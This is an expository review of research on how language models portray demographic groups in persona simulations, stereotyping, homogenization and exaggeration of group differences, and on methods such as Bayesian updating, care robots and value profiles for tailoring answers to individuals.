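Newer open models have a similar problem. Lutz and colleagues tested persona prompts and found that non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas had more marked words and less variety than others, while male personas were among the most varied. White personas also had clichés, such as yoga for women and beer for men.

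Adding detail to a persona doesn't reliably help. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, the full profiles raised overall diversity only from 1.621 to 1.713, compared with 1.910 for the participants. Bhattacharyya and Singla (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that richer descriptions made personas more alike and often less accurate across several models. Asking a model for many people's answers at once may work better than asking for one person's at a time. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) found that free-form answers from single personas were less varied, and less like real users' answers, than those from one prompt covering the whole population, though neither method did well.

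Flattening is easy to miss because each generated answer looks detailed. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared people's survey answers about how drone operators should handle their data with answers written by language models. A typical human answer had one theme and 12 words, while a typical generated answer had four themes and 31 words. Yet the generated answers were much more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the human answers. A developer who reads one reply from her Greek persona may be impressed by its nuance, and would need to compare many replies to notice how similar they are.

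### Flattering stereotypes

Very few of these portrayals are insulting. None of the top marked words in *Marked Personas* had a negative tone by the researchers' measure. Human writers used a wider range of stereotypes, including ugly ones that the models avoided. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, the models' Hispanic personas had an average tone of 0.81 on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), compared with 0.48 for Hispanic participants.

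Praise can do harm when it sets an expectation. Cheng and colleagues cite research linking the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and poor health. An assistant that admires the devotion of Greek daughters puts similar pressure on one who is exhausted and considering a care home for a parent. She might find the praise harder to object to than an insult, and a filter for offensive language wouldn't catch it. Cheng and colleagues note that in a rating guide OpenAI published in 2022, the item closest to stereotyping was whether an answer "denigrates a protected class".

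Trying to counter a stereotype can draw attention to it. Descriptions of men rarely mention that they are independent, and GPT-3.5 used "independent" as a distinguishing word only for women, perhaps because developers had tried to correct an older stereotype.

### Members use group terms too

A defender of these models could reply that their output simply follows the prompt. Someone asked to speak as a Black woman will naturally talk about being one, and real Black women might do the same.

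The reply has some force against *A Tale of Two Identities*, because its participants didn't know that the researchers were interested in race, whereas every prompt to the models specified a race. The participants' responses also showed group patterns. The words that distinguished Asian participants from White ones included "math" and "anime", and those that distinguished American Indian participants included "native", although with only 20 to 30 people per group, a few individuals could account for this. The way a prompt raises identity also matters, since Lutz and colleagues got fewer marked words when the persona stated its identity in reply to an interviewer.

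Even when Wang and colleagues asked members directly about life with their identity, which gave them every reason to speak in group terms, the members' answers were more varied than the models'. People asked to imitate a group also fall back on stereotypes. Among the human texts that Cheng and colleagues used for comparison, the most stereotyped were written by people imagining that they were Black, not by Black people describing themselves.

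For an assistant, the right comparison is usually how people describe themselves unprompted. The Greek daughter, for example, mentions her religion in passing and asks about her father. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave models programming problems along with irrelevant details about the user, and 65.6% of responses included greetings that reflected those details. Responses to easy problems contained more of these references than responses to hard ones, much as GPT-4 produced more caricature on broad topics.

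### When models stand in for research participants

These faults matter most when researchers use generated answers instead of asking people. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, distinguish two risks. The findings may be wrong, and some groups may suffer an epistemic injustice, meaning that the research misrepresents them as sources of knowledge. (This Khan is not the one who tested changes in question format.)

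In a study of stereotypes, researchers asked 193 people and five open models to rate 50 groups, such as Black transgender women. The models rated marginalised groups more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively. The average distance between the models' ratings and people's was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline based on variation in the human ratings. Accuracy was also uneven. For every model, a ratio comparing accuracy across subgroups fell below the researchers' four-fifths threshold for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status.

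The negative ratings and the flattering personas come from different tasks, so a model may write a glowing self-description for a group and still rate that group poorly. Developers who check only one kind of output could therefore miss the problem. The ratings are opinions about groups, so they don't test whether a model sounds like a group's members.

The alternative to a model's portrayal of a group is sometimes another outsider's, which may be no more accurate. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) asked people to predict how others would judge a text. Their errors rose sharply when they predicted the other gender's judgments, especially when women predicted men's, while GPT-OSS-120B's errors stayed fairly stable. A developer in California who replaces her model's idea of Greek daughters with her own may therefore make the portrayal less accurate.

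She could instead limit the model to what members have said. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) describes a chatbot that speaks for a group in discussions with outsiders, using the record of an earlier session with members. The chatbot distinguishes views the members shared from those of a single member who disagreed or had a different experience. When a subject didn't come up in the session, it says it is inferring an answer from the members' backgrounds. A Greek version could tell the daughter that most of the carers in one session thought a child should provide care at home, that one had moved her mother into a care home and did not regret it, and that nobody had mentioned what the parents wanted.

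## How answers are pulled towards the group average or exaggerate group differences

Comparing two sets of texts can show that generated Greek women are more alike than real ones, but not how well a generated answer fits a particular woman. Survey data can show this, because researchers can give a model one respondent's age, schooling and job, ask it to answer as she would, and compare its answers with hers.

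### Seven models and a thousand respondents

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran this test using 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and 55 questions, five from each of eleven topics. Seven models answered under three conditions. In the first, the model had no information about the user. In the second, it had a profile with the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, it had a conversation in which GPT-5, playing that person, asked for career or investment advice and mentioned similar facts.

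The alignment score is the correlation between the model's 55 answers and the person's own, averaged over all 1,000 people. A score of 1 would mean the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly. Because the formula uses raw answers, and some questions have four options while others have ten, even a model that always chose the middle option would score above zero.

The homogenization rate concerns the group's centre, which here is the median answer to each question among the group's real members. Let m be the model's answers for a person, h her own answers and c the centre. The rate is the share of people for whom

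distance(m, c) < distance(h, c)

where the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. Zhong and colleagues calculated the rate for groups defined by each of the six attributes and averaged the results. As a human baseline, they replaced the model's answers with those of another random member of the group, which gave about 50%. It could hardly have given anything else, because either of two random members is equally likely to be nearer the centre.

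Despite its name, the variance ratio is the standard deviation of the model's answers within a group divided by that of people's answers in the same group. A value below 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's.

Finally, the researchers used a permutation test to check whether the pull depends on the person's actual group. They shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the homogenization rate each time. If the real rate is higher than 95% of the shuffled rates, the model's answers are closer to the centre of the person's own group than chance would explain.

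| Model | Alignment: no information | Alignment: profile | Alignment: dialogue | Homogenization: profile | Homogenization: dialogue | Variance ratio: profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28.0% | 19.5% | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55.3% | 43.8% | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69.4% | 46.7% | 0.49 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 66.9% | 52.4% | 1.04 |
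| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 79.8% | 40.0% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 80.8% | 32.4% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83.2% | 71.7% | 0.57 |

Profiles improved alignment in five of the seven models, and those five passed the permutation test on all six attributes. GPT-5.1's alignment rose by only 0.03, but for 80.8% of users its answers were closer to the group's centre than the user's own answers were.

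Some models did not follow this pattern. With the profile, Qwen2.5-7B's answers fit people worse, but 69.4% of them were still pulled towards the centre. Llama-3.1-8B also did worse with a profile, but its answers mostly lay further from the centre than people's own, and it passed the permutation test on only one attribute. Zhong and colleagues think the model is too small to make much use of the profile. QwQ-32B, which reasons before it answers, had the strongest permutation result, although its answers varied slightly more than people's.

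The dialogue lowered homogenization in every model, but the alignment scores cast doubt on Zhong and colleagues' conclusion that conversation preserves more of what is distinctive about a person. After a dialogue, answers from GPT-5.1 and from DeepSeek-V3, which had the second-largest fall in homogenization, fitted people worse than they did with no information at all. GPT-5.1's answers moved away from the group without moving towards the person. Its homogenization rate was lower after career conversations than after investment ones (20.7% against 44.1%), but so was its alignment (0.539 against 0.574).

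The timing of the drop is also odd. In a test with 200 users, GPT-5.1's rate was 85.1% after one turn of career talk, 80.5% after three and 23.6% after five. Zhong and colleagues suggest that details about the individual had built up by the fifth turn, but two more exchanges about certificates and salaries seem unlikely to reveal what someone thinks about religion. Zhong and colleagues also tested four models on 80 real conversations, and three gave answers further from the group's centre than they did with a profile. This test measured only distance from the centre, so we can't tell from it whether the answers fitted the users better.

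### Five carers and one answer

Suppose five Greek carers rate, on a scale of 1 to 5, their duty to look after a parent at home, and their answers are 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model given only the information that they are Greek carers answers 3, the median, for each of them.

Four of the five gave an answer other than 3, so the model's answer is closer to the centre than theirs, and the homogenization rate is 80%. The model's answers have no variance. Yet 3 is the constant answer with the lowest total absolute error. Its errors are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, which add up to 5. The total is 6 for either 2 or 4, and higher for the other options.

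Suppose that a second model picks one of the five real answers at random for each carer. On average, its answers vary as much as the carers' do, and its expected homogenization rate is only 28%. (With 55 questions there would be few ties, and the rate would be near 50%.) But its average error is 1.28 points, compared with 1 for the model that always answers 3. The second model looks better on both measures of individuality, even though it uses no more information about any individual carer than the first.

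Good guesses of people's answers vary less than the answers themselves. If a profile explains a share s of the variance in people's answers, the guesses that minimize squared error have a standard deviation √s times that of the answers. If the profile explains 10% of the variance, the guesses should have a standard deviation about 0.32 times that of the answers.

GPT-5.1's ratio was 0.55, which would be right if the profile explained about 31% of the variance within each group. The profile probably explains less than that, since country, age and education usually explain little. So GPT-5.1's answers may well have varied more from profile to profile than the evidence warranted, even though they varied much less than people's answers.

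### Honest prediction and stereotyping

A guess near the group's centre is honest if the model has no better evidence about the person, has to give a single answer, and doesn't present the guess as the person's actual view. Suppose the fifth carer has told the model she could never put her father in a home. The same answer of 3 would now be stereotyping, because it disregards what she said. If the model answers 5 for her and 3 for the others, the total error falls from 5 points to 3, but the homogenization rate falls only to 60%. A high rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model has ignored what anyone said. Probability theory has a formula for how far a piece of evidence should move the guess.

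By this standard, the title *Alignment by Stereotyping* is too strong for the main result, because the models were given only a profile and had no individual evidence to disregard. A smaller experiment comes closer to showing stereotyping. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the profile plus short statements based on the person's own survey answers, such as that she strongly values family. Homogenization rose from 81.4% to 93.3%, although one would expect individual evidence to lower it. Zhong and colleagues call the result preliminary, and such statements are true of so many people that they may have given the model little information about the individual.

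An honest guess should also be about as good as the available information allows. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compare models' guesses with a table of the answers that real people with the same demographic details usually give. (This is not the Chen who developed SPICA.) They built the table from half of the survey respondents and tested it on others. On World Values Survey questions, the table predicted 38.8% of individual answers exactly. Two Claude and two Llama models, given the same details and asked for one answer, predicted between 17.0% and 24.9%. On American social attitudes, the best models roughly tied with the table. For values in other countries, a developer who wants an honest guess from group membership would do better to use a table like this than to ask a model.

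Simulating a whole population requires the full spread of answers, so best guesses are the wrong output. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), Bafna, MacComas and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area and their answers to 258 earlier questions. They registered its predictions for 22 new questions before anyone had answered them, so the model can't have memorised the results. The average variance of the simulated answers was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the people who later took the survey. Training the model on an earlier survey helped it rank the questions by variance, but it still understated how much people differ.

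Chen and colleagues found that the overall distribution of models' answers came much closer to the real one when the models gave a probability for each option than when they gave single answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar finding, that models describe a group's distribution better than they simulate it.

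### Overweighting what is distinctive

A system can also misjudge the group itself by exaggerating how much it differs from other groups. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) explains how people do this, using a model based on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's idea of representativeness. An attribute is representative of a group if it is much more common there than in a comparison group. Such attributes come to mind first, so people give them too much weight.

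Let P(t | A) be the true share of group A that gives answer t, and P(t | B) the share in the comparison group. In one version of the model, the believed share is proportional to

P(t | A) × [P(t | A) / P(t | B)]^θ

where θ is the strength of the distortion. At θ = 0 beliefs are accurate. The table shows an invented example with θ = 1, in which two groups say whether their sense of duty to their parents is low, middling or high.

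| Answer | Group A | Group B | Ratio A/B | Believed about A | Believed about B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 20% | 49% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 1 | 44% | 46% |
| High | 20% | 10% | 2 | 36% | 5% |

For group A, multiplying 30, 50 and 20 by the ratios gives 22.5, 50 and 40. Dividing each by their total, 112.5, gives the believed shares. "High" rises from 20% to about 36% because it is twice as common in A as in B, although it is the least common answer in both groups. For group B, the ratios are inverted. If the answers are scored 1, 2 and 3, the believed gap between the group averages is 0.6, three times the true gap of 0.2. The direction of the gap is still correct, which is what psychologists mean by a stereotype's "kernel of truth".

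A group's stereotype depends on the comparison group as well as the group itself. Bordalo and colleagues point out that red hair distinguishes the Irish from other Europeans, but Catholicism better distinguishes them from the Scots. By the same logic, people would overestimate how many Greeks feel obliged to care for their parents if they compared Greeks with the Dutch, and underestimate it if they compared Greeks with Georgians.

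They tested this with cartoon children in coloured T-shirts. Participants briefly saw 25 girls, 13 in purple and 12 in green, beside 25 boys. When the boys wore the same mix of colours, 35% of guesses wrongly named green as the girls' most common colour. When the boys wore blue instead of green, so that only the girls wore green, the figure rose to 46%, even though the girls' shirts had not changed. Similar experiments with unordered categories mostly produced the same effect, but results were weaker with ordered categories, such as numbers.

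For real groups, Bordalo and colleagues used American surveys on moral and political questions. In 109 of 111 comparisons, people overestimated the gap between conservatives and liberals. Some of the questions were about the positions of the Democratic and Republican parties, which can be more extreme than their supporters, so those beliefs may have been partly right. But the exaggeration was just as clear when the questions were about a "typical" liberal or conservative. For race and gender, however, the paper cites many studies in which people's beliefs were roughly accurate.

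### Do language models exaggerate too?

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, applied this theory to six language models, including GPT-4. They used a simple consequence of it:

believed average of A = true average of A + γ × (true average of A − true average of B)

A γ above 0 means exaggeration. On political questions, γ was 0.44 for people and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models. If the same γ holds for both parties, the believed gap between them is 1 + 2γ times the true one, or about 1.9 times for people and 2.2 to 4.3 times for the models. The values varied so much from question to question that I would not rank the models by them. The questions asked about the parties rather than their supporters, but people answered the same questions and exaggerated less. On a questionnaire about moral values, Llama3-8B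 understated the difference.

Warning a model about this bias, asking for its reasons or having it revise its answer often reduced exaggeration. Each method lowered GPT-4's score on a measure of exaggeration from 115 to between 25 and 33, compared with 18 in the survey data. But the warning raised Llama3-8B's score on the same questions, and a lower score doesn't guarantee a more accurate answer.

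Chen and colleagues found exaggerated group differences in somewhat newer models. They measured how much of the variance in answers lies between groups, and compared the models with people. Among Americans, political views explain about 10% of the variance in attitudes to gender roles, but they explained 60–69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% and up to 67%. These are extreme cases. For single answers, the models' figure exceeded people's by a median of 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model and survey.

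Part of the exaggeration comes from asking a model for one answer per person. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another accept a duty to care for their parents. A model that gives everyone the most common answer in their group will have the whole first group accept the duty and the whole second group reject it. The gap between the groups grows from 10 percentage points to 100, and group membership explains all of the variance. Pulling individuals towards their group's most common answer can therefore exaggerate differences between groups, even if the model doesn't give extra weight to distinctive answers.

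It can't be the full explanation, because the excess mostly remained when models gave probabilities for every option. It also doesn't explain why the models were often wrong about which group held a view most strongly. Chen and colleagues calculate that a team relying on the models to find that group would have picked the wrong one in at least half the cases.

The results also depend on whether a model answers as a member of a group or predicts what members will answer. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) asked people and two small models what they saw in abstract art and inkblots. They then used one of the same two models as a classifier to identify the group behind each answer from its words alone. With GPT-4o mini as the classifier, accuracy was close to chance (50%) both for real Republicans and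 Democrats (49.3%) and for GPT-4o mini's own Republican and Democratic personas (50.5%). Accuracy was higher for predictions of how each party's supporters would respond, at 65.0% when people made the predictions and 90.4% when GPT-4o mini did.

Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination", because the predicted differences matched neither people's answers nor the model's own persona answers. A language model may be better at spotting stereotypical differences than real ones, so their method could miss some real differences between people. Even so, a developer whose Greek and Dutch personas give similar answers shouldn't assume that the model will describe Greeks and the Dutch as similar.

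Other results are more favourable. In Baltimore, GPT-4.1 ranked the new questions by how much it expected city and county residents to differ, and its ranking was almost as accurate as one based on a second sample of real people would have been. It also did fairly well for Black and White residents, but failed for conservatives and liberals, who hardly differed on most of these questions. It predicted that Black residents would keep their windows open for less time than White residents, but the actual difference was small and in the opposite direction. The model had 258 real answers for each simulated person, so its predictions drew on much more than a group label.

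Of the seven models that Zhong and colleagues tested with profiles, five exaggerated the distances between groups, by 3% to 77%. Llama-3.1-8B roughly halved them. GPT-5.1 shrank them by about 5%, so the groups stayed about as far apart as they really are, even though it pulled most people towards their group's centre. But an average can hide large errors. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) found that personas changed two open models' answers to most American survey questions very little, but badly distorted the answers to a few questions and for some underrepresented subgroups.

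### Variety lost in alignment training

Training on ratings from people or another AI model could also remove variety, since it tends to fit a model to the average preference. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested this idea on five pairs of open models. Only one model in each pair had been trained this way.

The researchers asked each model to name the colour it associated with each of 199 words, twice for each of 150 simulated people. Asking twice helps show whether answers vary because people have different ideas or because each person's answers are inconsistent. If everyone shares the same vague idea of the colour of "obligation", one person's two answers will differ as much as two people's answers do. If people have different ideas, each person's two answers will be more alike than answers from different people. Real people showed the second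 pattern, whereas a model that answers at random shows the first, however varied its answers look.

No model came close to people's score on this test. In their summary of the findings, *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (2025), Murthy, Ullman and Hu report that models with alignment training were generally at least as uniform as their counterparts without it. The Gemma pair was an exception at higher temperatures. In a second test, about which animals or politicians resemble each other, a few models reached the human level, and none of them had alignment training.

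This is only indirect evidence about values, because a model could lose variety in its colour associations without losing it in its views on family duty. The models are also small (7 billion parameters) and now old. In one pair, the comparison model was a raw text predictor, so the difference could come from any part of the later training. But the result fits the overconfidence that other researchers found in persona answers after assistant training.

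Personas did little to restore the variety. Murthy and colleagues gave some simulated people a persona with a race, gender, home town, age and job, and gave others unrelated or scrambled text of the same length. That text increased variety more than the personas did.

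## Revising the group description with evidence about the person

Unlike a persona, a real user can tell the assistant what she herself thinks. Early in a conversation, the assistant may have only a group description to go on. It should treat the description as a starting guess about the Greek daughter and revise the guess as she talks. Statisticians have a standard formula for how much to revise it.

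### How much weight her own answers deserve

Suppose the daughter answers four differently worded questions about how strongly she feels obliged to look after her father at home. On a scale of 0 to 10, her answers are 3, 4, 4 and 5, which average 4. The average among Greek carers is 6. (These numbers are invented.) The assistant now has two imperfect estimates of her real view, 4 and 6.

The group mean misses a member's view by an average squared distance of τ², the within-group variance. Her own average misses it by σ²/n, where n is the number of answers and σ² is the noise in one answer, since she may misread a question or be having a bad day. If the noise in each answer is independent, the best combination weights each guess by the inverse of its squared error, which gives:

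estimate = w × (average of her own answers) + (1 − w) × (group mean)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

With τ² = 1, σ² = 1 and n = 4, w is 0.8 and the estimate is 4.4. If the assistant underestimates how much Greek carers differ from one another and takes τ² to be 0.25, w drops to 0.5 and the estimate rises to 5. She gave the same four answers, but the assistant now places her halfway between what she said and what Greeks say on average.

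| Answers from her | Weight on them if τ² = 1 | Weight on them if τ² = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

She would have to answer 16 questions to get the weight that four should have given her.

Underestimating how much a group's members differ is easy to miss in testing because it helps typical members. For a carer whose view is exactly the group's average, this mistake lowers the expected squared error after four answers from 0.16 to 0.06. For a carer two points away, it raises the error from 0.32 to 1.06. Across the whole group, underestimating the variance by a factor of four raises the squared error by 56%, while overestimating it by the same factor raises the error by only 12%. After a single answer, the two mistakes raise the error by the same amount. So a developer who doesn't know how much a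 group's members differ should usually assume that they differ a lot.

Language models don't calculate w, but some behave as if they used too low a value of τ². When Chen and colleagues asked about confidence in banks, for example, some models exaggerated the role of political views so much that a system relying on their answers would estimate the variance within political groups at a third of its real share. The larger models they tested exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

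The formula also assumes that her answers are about the specific question. As Re3Culture showed, answers to a general values questionnaire are much noisier evidence of her views on a care home, so they should count for less than a plain remark about her father.

### A care robot that starts from the group

CARESSES, a project by European and Japanese researchers that began in 2017, tried to build this kind of revision into a robot for older people. Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* that such a robot should know what a cultural group tends to share and that individuals differ in how they act on it. In one of their example scripts, written by nursing experts, the robot hugs Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who lives in Britain. It then asks whether she would prefer to be called "Kyria Maria" ("Kyria" is Greek for "Mrs"), and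 she says she would. The question is a good use of group knowledge because she could have said no, but she had no chance to refuse the hug.

Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots*, turned the idea into software with three layers. The general layer lists things from as many cultures as possible, such as tatami mats and tea sets, without any information about who uses them. The culture-specific layer gives the probability that a person of a given nationality has each habit or preference. The personal layer records what the robot has learned about this user, and the robot relies on the culture-specific layer only where the personal layer is empty.

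The probabilities come in five levels, from 0.05 ("very low") to 0.7 ("very high"). Even when the probability of a habit is "very high", there is a 30% chance that the user doesn't have it. The software might start with a probability of 0.7 that Dorothy Smith, an invented British user, does some sport. If she says she does none, the software records a 0 in the personal layer.

To choose a question, the software finds the most probable habit that it hasn't confirmed or ruled out, then checks whether it should ask something more basic first. If that habit is drinking green tea at breakfast, it first asks whether the person has breakfast at all. In one version, called pruning, a "no" removes every other question about breakfast.

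A more elaborate version treats the user's nationality as uncertain too. It uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which one answer can change the others. Bruno and colleagues give the example of an Italian woman from Alto Adige, a largely German-speaking province, for whom the robot might start at 70% Italian and 30% German. Suppose that ham at breakfast has a probability of 0.1 for Italians and 0.7 for Germans, and that cheese has the same two figures. If she says that she eats ham, then:

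- P(Italian | ham) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 25%
- P(cheese) rises from 28% to 55%

The same answer would make the robot more confident that she celebrates Pentecost Monday, a public holiday in Germany but not in Italy. That may be a good guess for someone in Alto Adige, but for a Roman who happens to like ham, the robot would be replacing an Italian stereotype with a German one.

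### The test on Italians and Germans

Bruno and colleagues tested how the software chose questions, without using a robot. They wrote an online form with 122 questions about sport, holidays, food and dealing with other people. They shared it mainly through social networks, and 124 Italians and 35 Germans responded. The researchers then replayed each person's answers, letting each version of the software choose the order of the questions, and counted how many questions it needed to find a given share of the person's positive answers.

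The best versions found half of a person's positive answers with under half the questions needed when asking in random order. Pruning saved questions but missed some habits, because people contradict themselves. For example, someone may say they don't have breakfast and then describe what they eat for breakfast. Pruning found every positive answer for only 35% of the Italians and 26% of the Germans, although it usually found at least 80% of a person's positive answers. A version that treated a "yes" as 80% certain instead of completely certain needed about as few questions and missed no positive answers.

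Random order is a very weak baseline, though. Even when the researchers started the software with the wrong nationality, such as 80% Japanese for an Italian, it still did better than random order. This is partly because the software could correct itself, and in more than 85% of the tests it ended up favouring the nationality the person had declared. It is probably also because some habits are common in all three countries, so asking about them early helps whoever the user is. The comparison with random order therefore doesn't show how much knowing someone's group helps.

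A fairer comparison is between starting with the declared nationality and starting with no information about nationality. Starting with the correct nationality gave better results for the Italians but made little difference for the Germans. For Germans who lived in Italy, starting from "Italian" generally worked better than starting from "German". Nationality helped most with holidays, which differ between countries by law, and much less with sport.

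The researchers estimated the probabilities themselves from online documents about typical Italian, German and Japanese habits. Such documents may reflect what people say about Italians more than what Italians do. Breakfast is also an easier subject than duty to a parent, because one honest answer nearly settles whether someone drinks coffee.

### The trial in care homes

A later trial ran the software on Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) reports on the 33 residents of care homes in England and Japan who completed the trial. Fifteen identified as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese. Twelve had the full robot for up to 18 hours over two weeks, 11 had a control robot, and ten had their usual care with no robot.

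The full robot had information about the resident's cultural background and started from it. The control robot lacked this information, so it might bow to an English resident and ask about sumo wrestling. In the second week, both robots adjusted to what residents had told them, but only the full robot used an answer on one subject to guess about other subjects.

| | Full robot | Control robot | Usual care |
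|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing before (0–100) | 83.0 | 74.2 | 82.8 |
| Emotional wellbeing after | 89.3 | 74.9 | 67.6 |
| Perceived cultural competence after one week (0–28) | 20.8 | 19.5 | – |
| Perceived cultural competence after two weeks | 22.4 | 21.3 | – |

Emotional wellbeing improved significantly more with the full robot than with usual care, but much of that gap comes from a steep fall in wellbeing among the ten people who had no robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been disappointed not to get one. The relevant comparison is between the two robots, and the mental health differences the paper reports between them fell just short of significance.

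The residents rated the control robot's cultural competence only about a point lower than the full robot's, and both ratings rose by a similar amount in the second week. This is weak evidence either way, because each group had about a dozen people. Even a much higher rating for the full robot would have been hard to interpret, because that robot also had more stored knowledge and could connect answers. *The CARESSES study protocol* describes the control robot as having the same functions but a "less valid and reliable" form of cultural competence. A robot that simply asked residents what they liked, without first guessing an interest such as sumo, would have been a better test of whether the group description was useful.

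### Describing a person by her values

A system can also replace the group description with a description of the person. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) did this with two language models in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. The first reads some of a person's past ratings, such as ratings of offensive messages, and writes a short text about the values that might explain those ratings. The second reads only that text and predicts the person's other ratings.

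They measured how much each kind of information reduced the second model's average loss, compared with no information about the person. Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with the person's actual ratings and 0.85 with the profile. The ratings then reduce the loss by 0.20 and the profile by 0.15, so the profile keeps 75% of the usable information in the ratings.

In the four large datasets tested, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70% of the usable information. In one of the four, the "raters" were abstract values and duties, not people. Five datasets included demographic details, and in four of them the profiles held more usable information than the full set of those details. The exception was a survey of American political opinions, where party and ideology are good predictors of the answers. Combining profiles with demographics generally worked best, so the group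 information still added something useful.

Sorensen and colleagues also used the profiles to form new groups. They took 100 profiles, picked a few that together predicted everyone's ratings well, and assigned each person to the one that fitted best. With ratings of toxic chatbot answers, two groups kept 60% of the usable information and did better than grouping people by country. One group had a high tolerance for offensive language and the other was sensitive to possible harm. When the researchers used four groups, each demographic group was spread almost evenly across them. For political opinions, by contrast, the software largely separated liberals from conservatives without being given their political labels.

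A profile of the Greek daughter might read, "Puts her father's own wishes ahead of what relatives think." She could read this and correct it, which she can't do with an average. She may need to, because several values can explain the same answers. If she says that a care home is acceptable, she may be thinking of her father's safety or of her own exhaustion, and the model has to pick one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles, but they haven't yet tested whether people feel the profiles represent them well.

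Demographic details add little once a system has a good account of someone's values. *ExpertIVS* (2026) gave models written accounts of individuals' values and had the models retake the World Values Survey as those people. Removing the demographic details lowered accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54%. The accounts gave direct cues to the answers, so the task probably required more recall than prediction. Models were poor at inferring demographics from values alone, recovering between 39.5% (Kenya) and 59.2% (the UK) of people's demographic answers.

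### Predicting values from a person's own statements

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, tested how well models can predict a person's views from other views that person has stated. They turned the World Values Survey answers of about 93,000 people into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". They then gave a model 50 to 200 of one person's statements and had it pick which other statements that person would endorse. The easier version of the test required only the general direction of the person's answer, while the harder version required the exact answer.

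| Method | General direction | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| The most common answer among the people who had answered most similarly | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained for this task | 74.7% | 60.6% |

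Given 200 of a person's statements, GPT-4o predicted that person's answers less accurately than a method that ignored the person and gave everyone the world's most common answer. When predicting exact answers, it also did worse than when it was given only demographics. The statements contained the information needed to do better, because a much smaller model learned to use them. A simple method that looked up people with similar answers also made use of them, although it needed access to the whole survey.

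In the easier version, 50 statements helped GPT-4o about as much as demographics did (60.6% against 60.3%). Adding demographics to the statements gave a marginal gain that was not significant. Newer models may use such statements better than GPT-4o, which is now old, but a developer can't assume that a model will make good use of whatever a user tells it.

### The label against the person

In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) tested more directly whether models rely on evidence about the person or on the group label. They gave eleven open models eight of an American's survey answers and asked the models to predict that person's other answers. Adding 15 demographic details, such as age and religion, reduced the typical model's error on individual answers by only 3% in one survey and 1% in another.

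The researchers then combined each person's eight answers with a different person's record. In reality, people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks or similar investments than people who earned $30,000 to $50,000. In the typical model's predictions, the gap was 51 points when sorted by the income in the borrowed record and 2 points when sorted by the real income of the person who gave the answers, so those answers had almost no effect on the gap.

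Someone's income may be hard to infer from eight answers, so some reliance on the label is reasonable. But an ordinary statistical model with the same information did better. When the researchers sorted people in the first survey by their true attributes, the statistical model reproduced 27% of the real differences between groups, compared with 12% for the typical language model.

A label is also least useful for predicting values. With the correct record, the typical model reproduced 76% of group differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of group differences in their attitudes. Roman Catholics in the survey were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government isn't responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement. In seven of the eleven models, atheists were more likely to say this.

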